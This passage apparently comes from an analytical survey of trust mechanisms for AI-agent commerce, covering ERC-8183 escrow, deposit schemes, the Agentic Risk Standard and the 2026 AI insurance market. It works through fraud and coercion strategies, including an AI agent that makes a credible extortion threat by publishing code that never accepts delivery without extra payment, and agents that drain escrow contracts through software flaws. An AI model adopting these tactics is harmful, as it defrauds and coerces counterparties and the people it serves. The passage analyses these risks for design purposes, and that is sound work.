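The bond deters a breach but may leave the buyer out of pocket, because the facilitator takes back only money that the seller hasn't yet spent. The challenger gets its costs and a small reward from the bond, and the rest goes to a neutral recipient, so nobody gains much by provoking a breach. Williamson makes a similar argument for offering a hostage that the captor doesn't value much.

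Sharma argues that faking a record under these rules takes real money, but most of that money would come back. Suppose one person controls both sides of a deal priced at 100, with a bond of 50. That person gets back the price and the bond when the deal settles. If the facilitator charges 1% and the money is tied up for a week at 10% annual interest, the record costs about 1.30. Thirty perfect records would cost about 39, which is little for an agent that hopes to be trusted with 1,000.

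The draft therefore advises buyers to give more weight to large deals and to records from many counterparties. Faking a large deal does cost more, because the fee rises with the price. Counting counterparties helps less, because thirty free wallets look like thirty customers unless each wallet must belong to a different principal.

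## ERC-8183: escrow with an evaluator

Escrow could spare the dataset buyer from paying a stranger first. The buyer would hand its 100 to a program, which would pay the seller only after someone had approved the work. *ERC-8183*, a draft standard by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (February 2026), sets out this kind of escrow for Ethereum. Each job has a client who pays, a provider who does the work, and an evaluator who decides whether the provider gets the money. The evaluator can be a person, an AI agent or another program, and the client can also take that role.

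### From funding to verdict

A job is always in one of six states, and only certain parties can move it to the next.

| State | Where the money is | Who can change the state |
|---|---|---|
| Open | With the client | The client, by funding or cancelling the job |
| Funded | In escrow | The provider, by submitting work; the evaluator, by rejecting the job; anyone, after the deadline |
| Submitted | In escrow | The evaluator, by approving or rejecting the work; anyone, after the deadline |
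| Completed | With the provider, less any fees | Nobody |
| Rejected | With the client | Nobody |
| Expired | With the client | Nobody |

The dataset sale would go like this:

1. The buyer creates a job that names the seller, the evaluator and a deadline a week away.
2. They set the price at 100 and the buyer funds the job. The buyer can't take the money back on its own before the deadline.
3. The seller cleans the data at a cost of 60, sends the file separately, and submits a reference to it, such as its hash.
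4. The evaluator checks the file and approves it, and the program pays the seller.

The code published with the standard deducts a platform fee and an evaluator's fee from the price. If these are 1% and 5%, the seller receives 94 and gains 34, while the buyer still gains 50.

Now suppose the evaluator finds duplicate rows and rejects the file. The buyer gets its 100 back and the seller has spent 60 for nothing. Removing the duplicates would take a minute, but rejection is final, so the seller needs a new job before it can try again. A participant in the forum discussion of *ERC-8183* contrasted this with Alkahest, an escrow system in which a provider can retry until the deadline. The seller should send its file to the evaluator first, because a buyer that already has a copy would keep both the data and the money after a rejection.

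If the evaluator is honest, competent and punctual, this arrangement protects both sides. The seller can see that the money exists before it starts work, and the buyer pays only for work the evaluator approves.

The standard was still a draft in late November 2026. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agent commerce, found limited use of it early in the year, apart from a related escrow on Virtuals, a platform for AI agents. By June a developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion had welcomed the first live deployment they knew of. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that the blockchains BNB Chain and World Chain have since adopted it. Some commenters objected to the standard's title, "Agentic Commerce", because the program works the same way whether its users are people or AI agents.

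### One verdict and no appeal

Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject any submission. If the buyer is the evaluator, it can take the file, reject it and collect the refund. The buyer gains 150 and the seller loses 60. If the seller secretly controls the evaluator, it can submit an empty file, approve it and gain 100 at the buyer's expense. Both bad outcomes from the original dataset sale are therefore still possible. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion pointed out that the second fraud leaves a normal record of a completed job.

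*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) ran the published escrow on a private copy of Ethereum. Each job was to compute the hash of a document, so there was only one right answer. The researchers scripted the evaluator's behaviour, so their counts show what the program permits, not how often evaluators cheat.

| Who decides | Wrong answers paid | Right answers paid |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator with full discretion | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
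| A program that checks the hash, if the evaluator starts it | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same program, if the provider can start it | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

Even a correct test did not protect the provider if the evaluator declined to run it. Letting the provider start the test solved this, although checking a hash used 3 to 21 times as much computation as a plain approval. A fixed test like this would help less in the dataset sale, because it would miss much of what matters there.

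If the evaluator gives no verdict by the deadline, the client can reclaim its money even if the provider has delivered. A dishonest client therefore only needs to bribe the evaluator to stay silent, not to give a false verdict. Crapis and colleagues suggest that an expired job might count slightly against the client or the provider in their reputation records, but they don't suggest a similar mark against the evaluator.

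The evaluator can also approve the work after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund yet, and Sun and colleagues confirmed that the program then pays. A buyer's agent should therefore claim its refund promptly, since it may lose the refund if the evaluator approves late.

Sellers also face a risk from hooks, which are programs that a client can attach to a job. A hook runs before and after most steps and can block them. A dishonest client could attach a hook that blocks every approval until the deadline, then collect a refund, which no hook can block. The seller's agent would have to inspect the hook before accepting the job. The published code limits clients to hooks that an administrator has allowed.

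### Money that leaves the escrow

Some jobs require working capital, money that a client gives an agent to use before anyone can check the result. Crapis and colleagues give the example of converting one token into another. Suppose a client wants to turn 10,000 USDC into DAI, another token meant to stay worth a dollar, and offers a fee of 20.

1. When the client funds the job, the 20 goes into escrow and the 10,000 USDC goes straight to the provider.
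2. The provider obtains 10,000 DAI and deposits it with the hook when it submits the job.
3. If the evaluator approves, the provider gets its fee and the hook releases the DAI to the client.

If the provider keeps the USDC and never submits anything, the client gets back the 20 in escrow after the deadline but loses 10,000, so the escrow protects only 0.2% of the money at risk. Morgan Guaranty was exposed in the same way in 1974, when it had paid its marks and was waiting for dollars.

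The client can lose its capital even after the provider has converted it. If the evaluator rejects the job or stays silent, the DAI goes back to the provider, who already has the client's USDC. The client must then rely on the provider to return the money voluntarily. In the dataset sale, by contrast, the seller bears the loss when the evaluator stays silent.

An atomic swap would avoid this risk for a plain exchange of tokens. But an agent that trades with its client's money over several weeks needs the capital before it starts. The Agentic Risk Standard proposes insurance for such cases.

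### What the published code leaves out

Under the standard, a client must state the price it expects when it funds a job, and the program must refuse if the recorded price differs. The main published code omits this check, although a short extract elsewhere in the same document includes it. Only the provider can set the price in the main code, so the dataset seller could raise it from 100 to 1,000 just before the buyer's payment goes through. If the buyer had authorised the program to draw that much, all of it would go into escrow. The buyer could recover it only if the evaluator rejected the job or let it expire.

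The program's administrator has more power still:

- It can change the fees after a client has funded a job. The program applies whatever rates are in force when the evaluator approves, and the only cap is that the two fees together can't exceed 100% of the price. The seller could finish the job and receive nothing.
- It can replace the whole program, including the rules for money already in escrow. A new version could send that money anywhere.

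The code also pays the evaluator only for approvals. In the dataset sale, the evaluator would earn 5 for approving the file and nothing for rejecting it, so it would have a reason to approve doubtful work. A fee that didn't depend on the verdict would remove this incentive.

Developers don't have to use this code, and a careful developer could fix all these problems. But an agent can't assume a program is safe just because it follows ERC-8183. The agent would need to check the code, the fees and who controls upgrades.

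### Bribery and random assignment

Mao and colleagues describe four attacks on evaluators:

- A provider bribes the evaluator to approve bad work.
- One attacker registers many evaluators under different names, so that a system choosing from the pool is likely to pick one of them.
- The same party controls both the provider and the evaluator.
- An attacker interferes with the assignment of an evaluator and inserts its own.

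The survey describes this group of attacks as more speculative than most of the others it covers. Bribery and shared control threaten ERC-8183 as written. The other two attacks matter only if a system assigns evaluators from a pool, which some developers propose as a fix for shared control.

One developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion had built such a system on a test network. The program could draw evaluators at random for jobs 24 hours after they pledged a stake. A larger stake gave an evaluator a better chance of selection, and it could lose that stake for bad verdicts. Clients could no longer appoint themselves, but a provider using another name could still be drawn to judge its own work. The developer acknowledged that a program can check that two addresses differ but not that different parties control them.

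Suppose a dishonest seller owns 10% of the total stake and submits empty files for jobs that pay 100. One time in ten, the program picks an evaluator the seller controls, and the seller collects the 100. It gains 10 per attempt on average, before fees. The scheme becomes unprofitable only if each rejection costs the seller more than about 11. AgentBond, another proposal in the *ERC-8183* discussion, would take a bond from sellers and pay it to the client if the job failed. Three reviewers would settle disputes by majority vote. The bond would stop the scheme, but an honest seller whose work the reviewers wrongly rejected would lose its bond as well as its pay.

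For bribes, Sun and colleagues work out how large an evaluator's bond has to be. It deters a direct bribe if

*b* > *g* / (*tq*)

where *b* is the bond, *g* is what the attacker stands to gain, *t* is the number of evaluators who must approve, and *q* is the chance that a false approval costs an evaluator its bond. A seller that gets an empty file approved gains 100. If *q* is one half, a single evaluator needs a bond of more than 200, or three evaluators need more than 67 each. If nobody can prove later that the cleaning was poor, *q* is close to zero and no realistic bond is large enough. Penalising only false approvals creates a further problem, because evaluators may then reject good work to be safe.

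These incentives have hardly been tested with real money. Evaluators on the test network got their stakes for free, and according to a later post in the *ERC-8183* discussion, the developer dropped the staking requirement while preparing for an audit. BNB Chain's version sends disputes to UMA, an outside service, which lets the losing side appeal but adds another party whose judgement both sides have to accept.

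### AI models as evaluators

Agents that trade quickly and in small amounts will often need an AI model to judge the work. Sun and colleagues asked 14 models to judge 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. By those ratings, 48 answers were good enough and 72 were not. The results for four Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, show the trade-off.

| Model | Poor answers approved, of 72 | Good answers not approved, of 48 |
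|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The models that approved fewer poor answers also approved fewer good ones, which would protect buyers but harm sellers. The error rates may not carry over to real jobs, because helpfulness is a vaguer standard than a well-written contract and stronger models are available.

Requiring approval from a Gemma model from Google as well as Qwen3.5 9B reduced the number of poor answers approved only from 19 to 17. Those two were excluded because Gemma gave no usable verdict on them, and it approved the other 17. Adding a third model and deciding by majority raised the number to 34. A bond would not prevent mistakes that several models share, because bribery doesn't cause them.

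ThoughtProof, which builds software for this kind of checking, reported a smaller test in the *ERC-8183* discussion. Three models from different companies agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases but disagreed on 10 of 50 borderline ones. The company wrote the borderline cases itself, and one disagreement came from a factual error. Disputes between agents would probably involve more borderline cases than clear ones.

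The escrow program must also be able to read the verdict. GLM-5.3, another of the 14 models, gave no usable verdict on 39 of the 120 answers, nearly always because it used up its text allowance before finishing. Each of those jobs would have ended in a refund. When the researchers read all the models' answers more leniently, without changing any score, 91 refunds at the deadline became 67 payments and 24 rejections, which shows that a provider can go unpaid because of a formatting error in someone else's software.

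### Does escrow remove the need for trust?

Xu argues that two agents using a smart contract need to trust only the code and the blockchain, not each other. Xu's example is a computing job in which the provider submits a cryptographic proof of completion and the contract checks it. The claim is reasonable for that job, as long as the proof covers what the client wanted and nobody can replace the contract's code.

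It doesn't hold for the dataset sale under ERC-8183. Both sides have to trust the evaluator, and with the published code they also have to trust the administrator. But trusting an evaluator may be easier than trusting a stranger who is selling data. An evaluator that handles thousands of jobs has more future business to lose than a seller with one customer, and it may have no stake in the outcome.

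A buyer would still need some way to tell good evaluators from bad ones. EtherWorld describes each completed job as part of a verifiable record that future clients can consult. But Sun and colleagues show that ERC-8183 requires only some reference to the work, which need not be a hash of its contents, so the same reference and approval could accompany either a good file or a worthless one. The record can therefore show how many jobs an evaluator has approved, but not whether it was right to approve them.

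### Escrow without a judge

Instead of appointing an evaluator, both sides could put up deposits that they lose if they cheat. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, propose a version for digital goods whose hash the buyer already knows. Suppose the seller has finished cleaning the dataset and a source the buyer trusts has published the hash of the finished file. With deposits of 50 each, the sale works as follows:

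1. The seller puts the price and the hash into a program and deposits 50.
2. The buyer pays in 150, which covers the price and its own deposit.
3. The seller sends the file to the buyer in encrypted form.
4. The buyer decrypts the file, compares its hash with the published one, and either accepts or complains.

If the buyer accepts, the seller gets the 100 and both deposits go back. If the buyer complains, it has to submit the file as the seller signed it, and the program checks the hash. If the file is wrong, the seller loses its deposit and the buyer gets everything back. If the complaint is false, the buyer loses its deposit and the seller still gets paid. If the buyer submits something unreadable, the program destroys both deposits and the price. If the buyer never responds, all the money stays locked permanently.

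The table includes the 60 that the seller has already spent on cleaning.

| Seller sends | Buyer's response | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right file | Accepts | +40 | +50 |
| The right file | Complains falsely | +40 | 0 |
| The right file | Never responds | −110 | 0 |
| The wrong file | Complains | −110 | 0 |
| An unreadable file | Has everything destroyed | −110 | −150 |
| An unreadable file | Accepts anyway | +40 | −100 |

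A buyer that receives the right file does best by accepting it, because the buyer would lose 50 with any other response. A seller that sends the wrong file can expect the buyer to complain successfully. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that honesty is the only stable outcome for two self-interested parties, as long as both deposits are above zero.

The last two rows weaken that conclusion. In the paper's analysis, a buyer that receives an unreadable file chooses to have everything in escrow destroyed, which costs it 150. But it would lose only 100 by accepting the file, because it would get its deposit back. A seller that never had the right file could therefore copy the published hash, send random text and count on the buyer to accept. To deter this fraud, the buyer has to be willing to lose another 50 to punish the seller.

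Two earlier systems, BitHalo and BitBay, depend even more on that willingness. They return the deposits only if both sides confirm that the deal went well. They don't check the file, so they can be used for work with no known hash, such as a dataset that nobody has cleaned yet. But a buyer that receives a badly cleaned file can punish the seller only by giving up its own deposit.

### Deposits as a weapon

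A buyer willing to burn its deposit can also use the threat against an honest seller. Suppose the seller has delivered the right file, and the buyer demands 40 to accept it. If the buyer never responds, it loses its deposit of 50, but the seller loses 150 (the price plus its own deposit). A seller that believes the threat is better off paying the 40.

If the buyer cares only about this one sale, it is bluffing, because once the seller refuses, the buyer gets 50 back by accepting and nothing by staying silent. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's proof relies on this reasoning, and they note that it doesn't cover a party willing to take a loss to hurt the other.

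An AI agent could make the threat believable as Schelling's house buyer did, by removing its own choice. It could show the seller its code, which never accepts a file until the extra 40 arrives. It could also build a reputation for carrying out its threats. If it burns 50 once and the next hundred sellers each pay 40, it comes out 3,950 ahead. An agent that makes many purchases could build this reputation much more easily than a person who makes one a year.

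Larger deposits make the threat more expensive to carry out but don't remove it. With deposits of 300 each, the buyer's silence would cost the buyer 300 and the seller 400. Raising only the buyer's deposit, to 200, would make its silence cost the buyer 200 and the seller 150. But the seller could then make a stronger threat before delivery. Withholding the file would cost the seller 150, while the buyer would lose a file worth 150 and its deposit of 200.

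The program could instead pay the seller automatically if the buyer didn't respond within a week. But then a seller that had sent nothing would also get paid unless the buyer objected. The program can't check what the seller sent, so someone would have to judge the objection.

### Who can open the vault

ERC-8183's published code keeps the escrowed money for every job in one program, so a single flaw or a stolen administrator's key could expose all of it. If 10,000 jobs each have 100 in escrow, that is 1 million. AI systems have become much better at finding flaws in software, and anyone can examine a program on a public blockchain. Developers can use the same systems to check their code before launch, but an attacker needs to find only one flaw that they missed.

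An administrator with the power to upgrade the program can use it to repair a flaw or to take the money. A mandatory delay before each upgrade would warn users, but under ERC-8183 neither side can leave a funded job on its own before the deadline. Two days' notice would not help a client whose job had a month left unless the evaluator agreed to reject the job.

Mathematical proof can rule out some errors in the code. *Extracting Smart Contracts Tested and Verified in Coq* (2020) presents an escrow program with a machine-checked proof that it pays out correctly. The proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol to the end, but the buyer can choose never to confirm that the goods arrived. Proving the code correct would therefore not protect a seller from the extortion described above.

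Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss a similar weakness in agreements between countries. A state could place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke a promise not to attack. But if advanced AI made that state powerful enough, it might take the assets back by force. The third party could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, so the state would have to strike the third party and its original target at the same time to recover them.

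That defence depends on having time to react. An agent that finds a flaw in an escrow program may be able to empty it in a single transaction, taking its own deposit along with everyone else's. A deposit can therefore deter only agents that can't break into the program holding it. As agents get better at finding flaws, deposits may be least effective at restraining those most able to profit from a breach.

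## The Agentic Risk Standard: collateral and insurance

Under ERC-8183, escrow held only the provider's fee of 20 USDC, not the 10,000 USDC that the client handed over for conversion. The Agentic Risk Standard (ARS) is a proposal for protecting that 10,000. The provider pledges collateral, and an underwriter, who accepts a defined loss in return for a premium, covers the rest. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe the standard and test it in a simulation. They work at Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, two universities and two companies that build tools for agents, t54 and Virtuals.

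The standard treats a job differently depending on whether the client must hand over money before anyone can check the result. When an agent writes a report, the client risks only the fee, so escrow with an evaluator is enough. An agent that trades or exchanges currency needs working capital first, and the client can buy cover for that money. Some jobs, such as tax filing, don't fit this division well. Hua and colleagues class tax filing as risking only the fee, but they also note that a wrong return can bring penalties and an audit, and refunding the fee would not cover those costs.

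### Changing ten dollars

In the paper's example, a user called Andy has an assistant agent hire a provider to convert 10 US dollars to Canadian dollars by a deadline.

1. The assistant offers a fee of $0.50 and the provider asks for $2.00. They settle on $2.00 and both sign a hash of the final agreement.
2. The assistant puts the $2.00 in escrow.
3. The provider asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter agrees for a premium of $0.20, provided that the provider posts $1 as collateral.
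4. Andy pays the premium and the provider locks the collateral.
5. The assistant signs for the release of the $10, and so does either Andy or the underwriter. The money then goes to the provider.
6. The provider changes the money through a bank and submits the receipt as evidence.
7. An evaluator checks the evidence against the agreement. If the job succeeded, the provider gets its fee and its collateral back. If it failed in a way the policy covers, Andy gets the fee back, the provider can lose its collateral, and Andy can claim his loss up to an agreed limit.

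If Andy had hired the provider without an assistant, his signature or the underwriter's would be enough to release the money. If he declines to pay the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, he can cancel the job or sign a statement accepting the whole risk.

Only a person can pay the premium or sign that statement, so Andy has to act at least once in every job of this kind. This makes it harder for a hijacked assistant to send his money away, but it would be tiresome for someone whose agent makes hundreds of small trades. Chandler Fang, t54's founder and one of the paper's authors, told Fortune (2026) that everyone was focusing on transactions with a human in the loop rather than those that agents carry out alone, but the standard still needs a human to pay and sign.

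Suppose the provider simply keeps the $10, and the policy covers Andy's full loss.

| | Job succeeds | Provider keeps the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Andy | Pays $2.20 for the service | −$0.20 |
| Provider | +$2.00 | +$9.00 |
| Underwriter | +$0.20 | −$8.80 |

Andy is well protected, but the provider makes $7 more by stealing than by doing the job. Collateral alone would deter the theft only if it exceeded $8. Because the provider has only $1 at stake, the underwriter has to rely on the provider's wish for future business or on finding someone to sue. The $0.20 premium covers the underwriter's $9 exposure only if fewer than about 2.2% of such jobs fail.

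Andy also depends on the underwriter to pay. ARS allows a program to hold the underwriter's reserves and pay valid claims automatically, but this is optional. Without it, Andy is relying on the underwriter's promise instead of the provider's. ARS leaves transfers to payment systems such as x402, which can't hold money back, so the escrow and the collateral need separate software.

### Sizing the collateral and the premium

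In the simulation, the underwriter starts from an imperfect estimate of the chance that a job will fail:

*r* = *p*(1 − *fn*) + (1 − *p*)*fp*

Here *p* is the true chance of failure, *fn* is the rate at which the underwriter mistakes bad jobs for good ones, and *fp* is the rate at which it mistakes good jobs for bad ones. The collateral *D* depends on this estimate and on *M*, the working capital:

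*D* = *M* / (1 + exp(−*s*(*r* − *m*)))

The provider must post half of *M* when the estimated risk equals *m*. The larger *s* is, the more abruptly the requirement rises around that point. The premium then covers the underwriter's expected loss on the remainder, plus a loading *λ* for costs, capital and profit:

premium = *r*(*M* − *D*)(1 + *λ*)

For example, a job might have working capital of 1,000 and a true failure risk of 10%. The underwriter misses 20% of bad jobs and wrongly suspects 5% of good ones, so it estimates the risk at 0.08 + 0.045, or 12.5%. With *m* at 20% and *s* at 10, the provider must post 321 as collateral. The underwriter's expected loss on the other 679 is 85, and a loading of 20% brings the premium to 102. If the job fails, the client gets 321 from the collateral and 679 from the underwriter. With a perfect estimate, the premium would have been 88, so the client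 pays more because of the underwriter's false alarms.

Hua and colleagues compared 20 combinations of *m* and *s*, and this one reduced user losses the most, by 44%. It produces the following terms for a job of 1,000 with a loading of 20%:

| Estimated risk | Collateral | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 10 |
| 5% | 182 | 49 |
| 10% | 269 | 88 |
| 20% | 500 | 120 |
| 40% | 881 | 57 |
| 60% | 982 | 13 |

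The premium falls again at high risk because the provider's collateral covers nearly everything. A client therefore can't use the premium to judge a provider, because insuring against one that fails 60% of the time costs almost as little as insuring against one that fails 1% of the time.

This rule suits accidents better than theft. A provider with an excellent record posts 130 and receives 1,000, so it could gain 870 by disappearing. As in Gatta and colleagues' model, a good reputation increases the amount a provider could steal. An underwriter worried about theft would have to ask for far more collateral than many honest providers could afford to lock up.

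### Five thousand simulated jobs

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs using rules they chose, without trying to match a real market. The sums at stake average about 112, with a median of 55 and a few much larger ones. The chance of failure varies between providers and averages 15%. Each client sees an imperfect record of the provider's last 100 jobs and buys cover if the expected loss is greater than the premium. Providers agree to post collateral 90% of the time when it is very small, but only 10% of the time when it equals the whole sum. When a provider refuses, half of the clients go ahead without cover and the rest cancel.

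With perfect risk estimates, raising the loading from 0 to 1, which makes cover more expensive, cut the share of jobs with cover from 44.6% to 12.6%. Compared with a market without underwriting, user losses were 61% lower at a loading of 0 and 24% lower at a loading of 1.

The 61% figure overstates the benefit to users because the simulation doesn't count premiums as a cost to them. With no loading, users on average pay the underwriter as much as they get back. The insurance protects individual users from large losses but doesn't make users as a group richer. They gain only from the collateral that providers forfeit and from avoiding some bad deals.

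The paper's figures for avoided failures are hard to reconcile. In the test of loadings, underwriting reduced failures by 12% to 23%. In a test of estimation errors, the paper gives about 19% as the highest reduction but reports 40–42% elsewhere in the same test. In this simulation, collateral prevents failures only by cancelling some deals, not by making providers more careful. If the underwriter asks for half the sum, half of the providers refuse and half of those deals are cancelled, so a quarter of the trade disappears, including jobs that would have gone well.

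When the underwriter missed every risk and raised no false alarms, it ended at −67,483. It estimated zero risk for every job, so it charged nothing. About 82% of jobs had cover, and 4,100 jobs averaging 112 with a 15% failure rate would produce claims of roughly 69,000. The loss therefore came from paying claims without collecting premiums. User losses fell by as much as 91% in this part of the test, but only because the simulated underwriter keeps paying claims after its money runs out. A real underwriter would stop paying, and later clients would receive nothing.

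### Why a fair premium is not enough

With perfect estimates and no loading, the underwriter lost 1,412 over the 5,000 jobs. Hua and colleagues conclude that a fair premium can't cover rare large losses and that a positive loading is necessary, but their equations don't support that reading of the result. The premium and the expected payout on each job are both *p*(*M* − *D*), so the expected profit is zero whatever the job's size or risk. Clients can't exploit the underwriter either, because every job is priced correctly.

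A single run can end below zero by chance. About 2,230 jobs were insured. With the paper's distribution of sums and risks, chance would typically move the final balance by about 3,700 in either direction if providers posted no collateral, or by about 2,500 if they posted a third of each sum. Roughly three runs in ten would therefore end at −1,412 or lower. The test of estimation errors also produced −1,412, but this isn't a second piece of evidence, because the settings match and the simulation uses a fixed random seed. Hua and colleagues could have determined whether the loss was due to chance by running the simulation many times with different seeds.

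There is a better argument for a loading, and it comes from ruin theory, the branch of insurance mathematics that studies how insurers run out of money. Suppose an underwriter starts with 1,000 and covers one job after another, each with a 10% chance of costing it 100. If it charges the fair premium of 10, its balance drifts up and down with luck. It has roughly a 60% chance of running out within 5,000 jobs, and it is certain to run out eventually. If it charges more than the expected loss, the chance that it ever runs out is at most

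exp(−*Ru*)

where *u* is its starting reserve and *R* is roughly twice the average profit per job divided by the variance. A loading of 20% raises the premium to 12. *R* is then about 0.004, and the chance of ruin is at most 2%.

The variance of losses matters as much as the profit. Suppose each job instead has a 0.1% chance of costing 10,000. The expected loss is still 10 and ARS would still charge 12, but the underwriter would need about 110 times the reserve to be equally safe. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes accounting for this by adding a charge to the premium based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. That average is 100 for the first kind of job and 200 for the second, so a charge of 5% of the average would raise the premiums to 17 and 22.

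These calculations assume that failures are independent, as they are in Hua's simulation. A fault in a model that many providers share would make their failures correlated, and Xu and colleagues show that covering more customers does not average out this kind of risk.

### Careless clients and staged losses

Insurance can make people less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose a client can hire a careful provider for 20 or a cheap one for 10 to handle 1,000. The careful one loses the money 2% of the time and the cheap one 5%. Without cover, the careful provider costs the client 40 on average, including losses, and the cheap one costs 60. If the client has full cover at the same premium for either, it will choose the cheap one.

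An underwriter that can tell the providers apart will charge more to cover the cheap one, and ARS allows this because the underwriter quotes for each job. For differences it can't see, the underwriter can make the client bear part of any loss. If the client bears 40% of the loss, the careful provider costs the client 28 and the cheap one 30, before the premium. Xu and colleagues include this kind of loss-sharing in their contract, along with a deductible and an upper limit on claims.

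The researchers also propose monitoring the agent as it works and stopping it for review when the review would prevent more loss than it costs. A timely review can prevent a loss, while a higher premium only moves it to someone else. When they applied this rule to records of 1,000 real coding jobs, the average of the worst 5% of losses fell by 72%. They estimated the losses using their own rules because nobody had recorded what mistakes in those jobs would have cost.

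Fraud is harder to prevent than carelessness. For the job in the table with an estimated risk of 1%, one person could secretly control both the client and the provider. The provider would keep the 1,000 and forfeit 130, while the client would claim the full 1,000 back. After paying a premium of 10, the fraudster would be 860 ahead. If the client had to bear a fifth of the loss, the fraud would still bring in 660, because the money the client loses is already in the provider's wallet.

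The simulation has no such fraud because its providers fail at random, but the wash trading on x402 shows how easily one party can pose as two. An underwriter would have to know who controlled both sides, or demand collateral close to the full sum until it did. It could also refuse claims unless there was evidence that the money had gone to an independent third party, such as the bank in Andy's example.

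### Clients who know more than the underwriter

The underwriter also faces adverse selection, because clients are more likely to buy cover when they know their provider is likely to fail. Suppose half of the providers in a market fail 5% of the time and half fail 25%, and the underwriter can't tell which is which. It covers 1,000 per job without collateral and charges everyone 150, enough to pay for the average risk. Clients who know that their provider is good expect to lose only 50, so they don't buy. Clients of the bad providers expect to lose 250, so they do, and the underwriter loses an average of 100 on each job it covers. If it raises the price to 250, it breaks even but still covers only the bad half of the market.

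Insurers usually respond by finding out more about each customer and charging accordingly. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend testing each agent in the conditions where it will work, having experts try to break it, and repeating the tests regularly. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in such testing. The report cites precedents from nuclear insurers, who have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers, who offer discounts of up to 25% for good security.

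Some evidence suggests that careful selection improves insurers' results. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the best-performing quartile paid out a much smaller share of its premiums in claims than the market as a whole. The gap between the best and worst quartiles also widened during the 2020 ransomware surge. But because the comparison sorts insurers by their results, luck alone would produce some gap.

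An underwriter could also study records of what each agent has done. Xu and colleagues compare a single price per product with prices based on the customer, the task and the agent's actions. On simulated customers, the more specific prices reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per job. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000, which would drive them away. However, the researchers' own rules determined both the losses and the prices. On 5,000 real coding jobs, their risk score rated a failed job as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An underwriter relying on that score would still misprice many jobs, and clients who could judge the risk better could exploit the errors.

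### Insurance on sale in 2026

Few insurers offer anything like Andy's ten-dollar policy yet. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026 came from ordinary business policies that neither mentioned AI nor charged for it. Insurers call this silent coverage, and many have started to remove it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. The exclusion, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage arising out of any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, as Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*. This definition is broad enough to include agents built on language models. By mid-2026, 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions were in force across 49 states, according to Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions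 Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. Insurers don't necessarily apply the exclusions they file, so the count doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. Some British insurers are instead writing AI cover explicitly into their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

CG 40 47 applies to general liability policies, which mainly cover physical injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. If an agent sends working capital to the wrong account, the loss is financial, so its principal would more likely turn to a cyber or professional policy. Cyber policies usually require a security failure such as unauthorised access. However, Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) points out that an agent can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave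 it. Most cyber insurers were clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions, but some in the industry were discussing exclusions for costly decisions by agents working as designed, the losses clients would most want covered.

Several companies now sell insurance specifically for AI. Armilla, AXA XL and Munich Re's aiSure cover risks such as false outputs, poor performance and intellectual property infringement. CFC has added AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Trout and colleagues put the highest coverage limits at $50 million and describe the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

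The closest match to ARS combines insurance with checks on the agent. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that Lovable, which makes a coding agent, passed AIUC's certification in August. The certification has 51 requirements, with attacks by outside testers every quarter. Customers get insurance through Lloyd's of London against the failures the certification is meant to prevent. Stan argues that this means someone loses money if the controls fail. How much AIUC itself loses depends on how much of the loss it passes to the insurers at Lloyd's. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that the startup Harbor raised $10 million for a similar approach. Harbor plans to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and put its own money behind the remaining risk.

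Buyers will have to read these policies closely. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers avoid paying thousands of claims at once by excluding losses caused by the underlying AI model, including those from hallucinations (false or invented outputs). This exclusion could leave out much of what a client wants to insure. It would also lead to disputes, because without detailed logs nobody can tell whether the model or the provider's setup caused a wrong payment.

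These insurers have little claims history to work from. Xu and colleagues write that AI agents have no history of closed claims yet, and public databases list incidents but rarely their cost. Hinton describes an analysis by Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies evidence to underwriters. In 92% of the 357 incidents analyzed, no standard security control would have helped, so the checklists cyber insurers already use may be of little help in assessing an agent. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, but they call the data too noisy for strong conclusions and think the largest losses are growing.

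A claims record would also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. They therefore want insurers to set prices mainly from repeated tests of the current agent. ARS's underwriter would need such results before each job, and for Andy's exchange it would have to pay for the testing out of a 20-cent premium.

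## Proof-carrying contracts: blocking a breach before it happens

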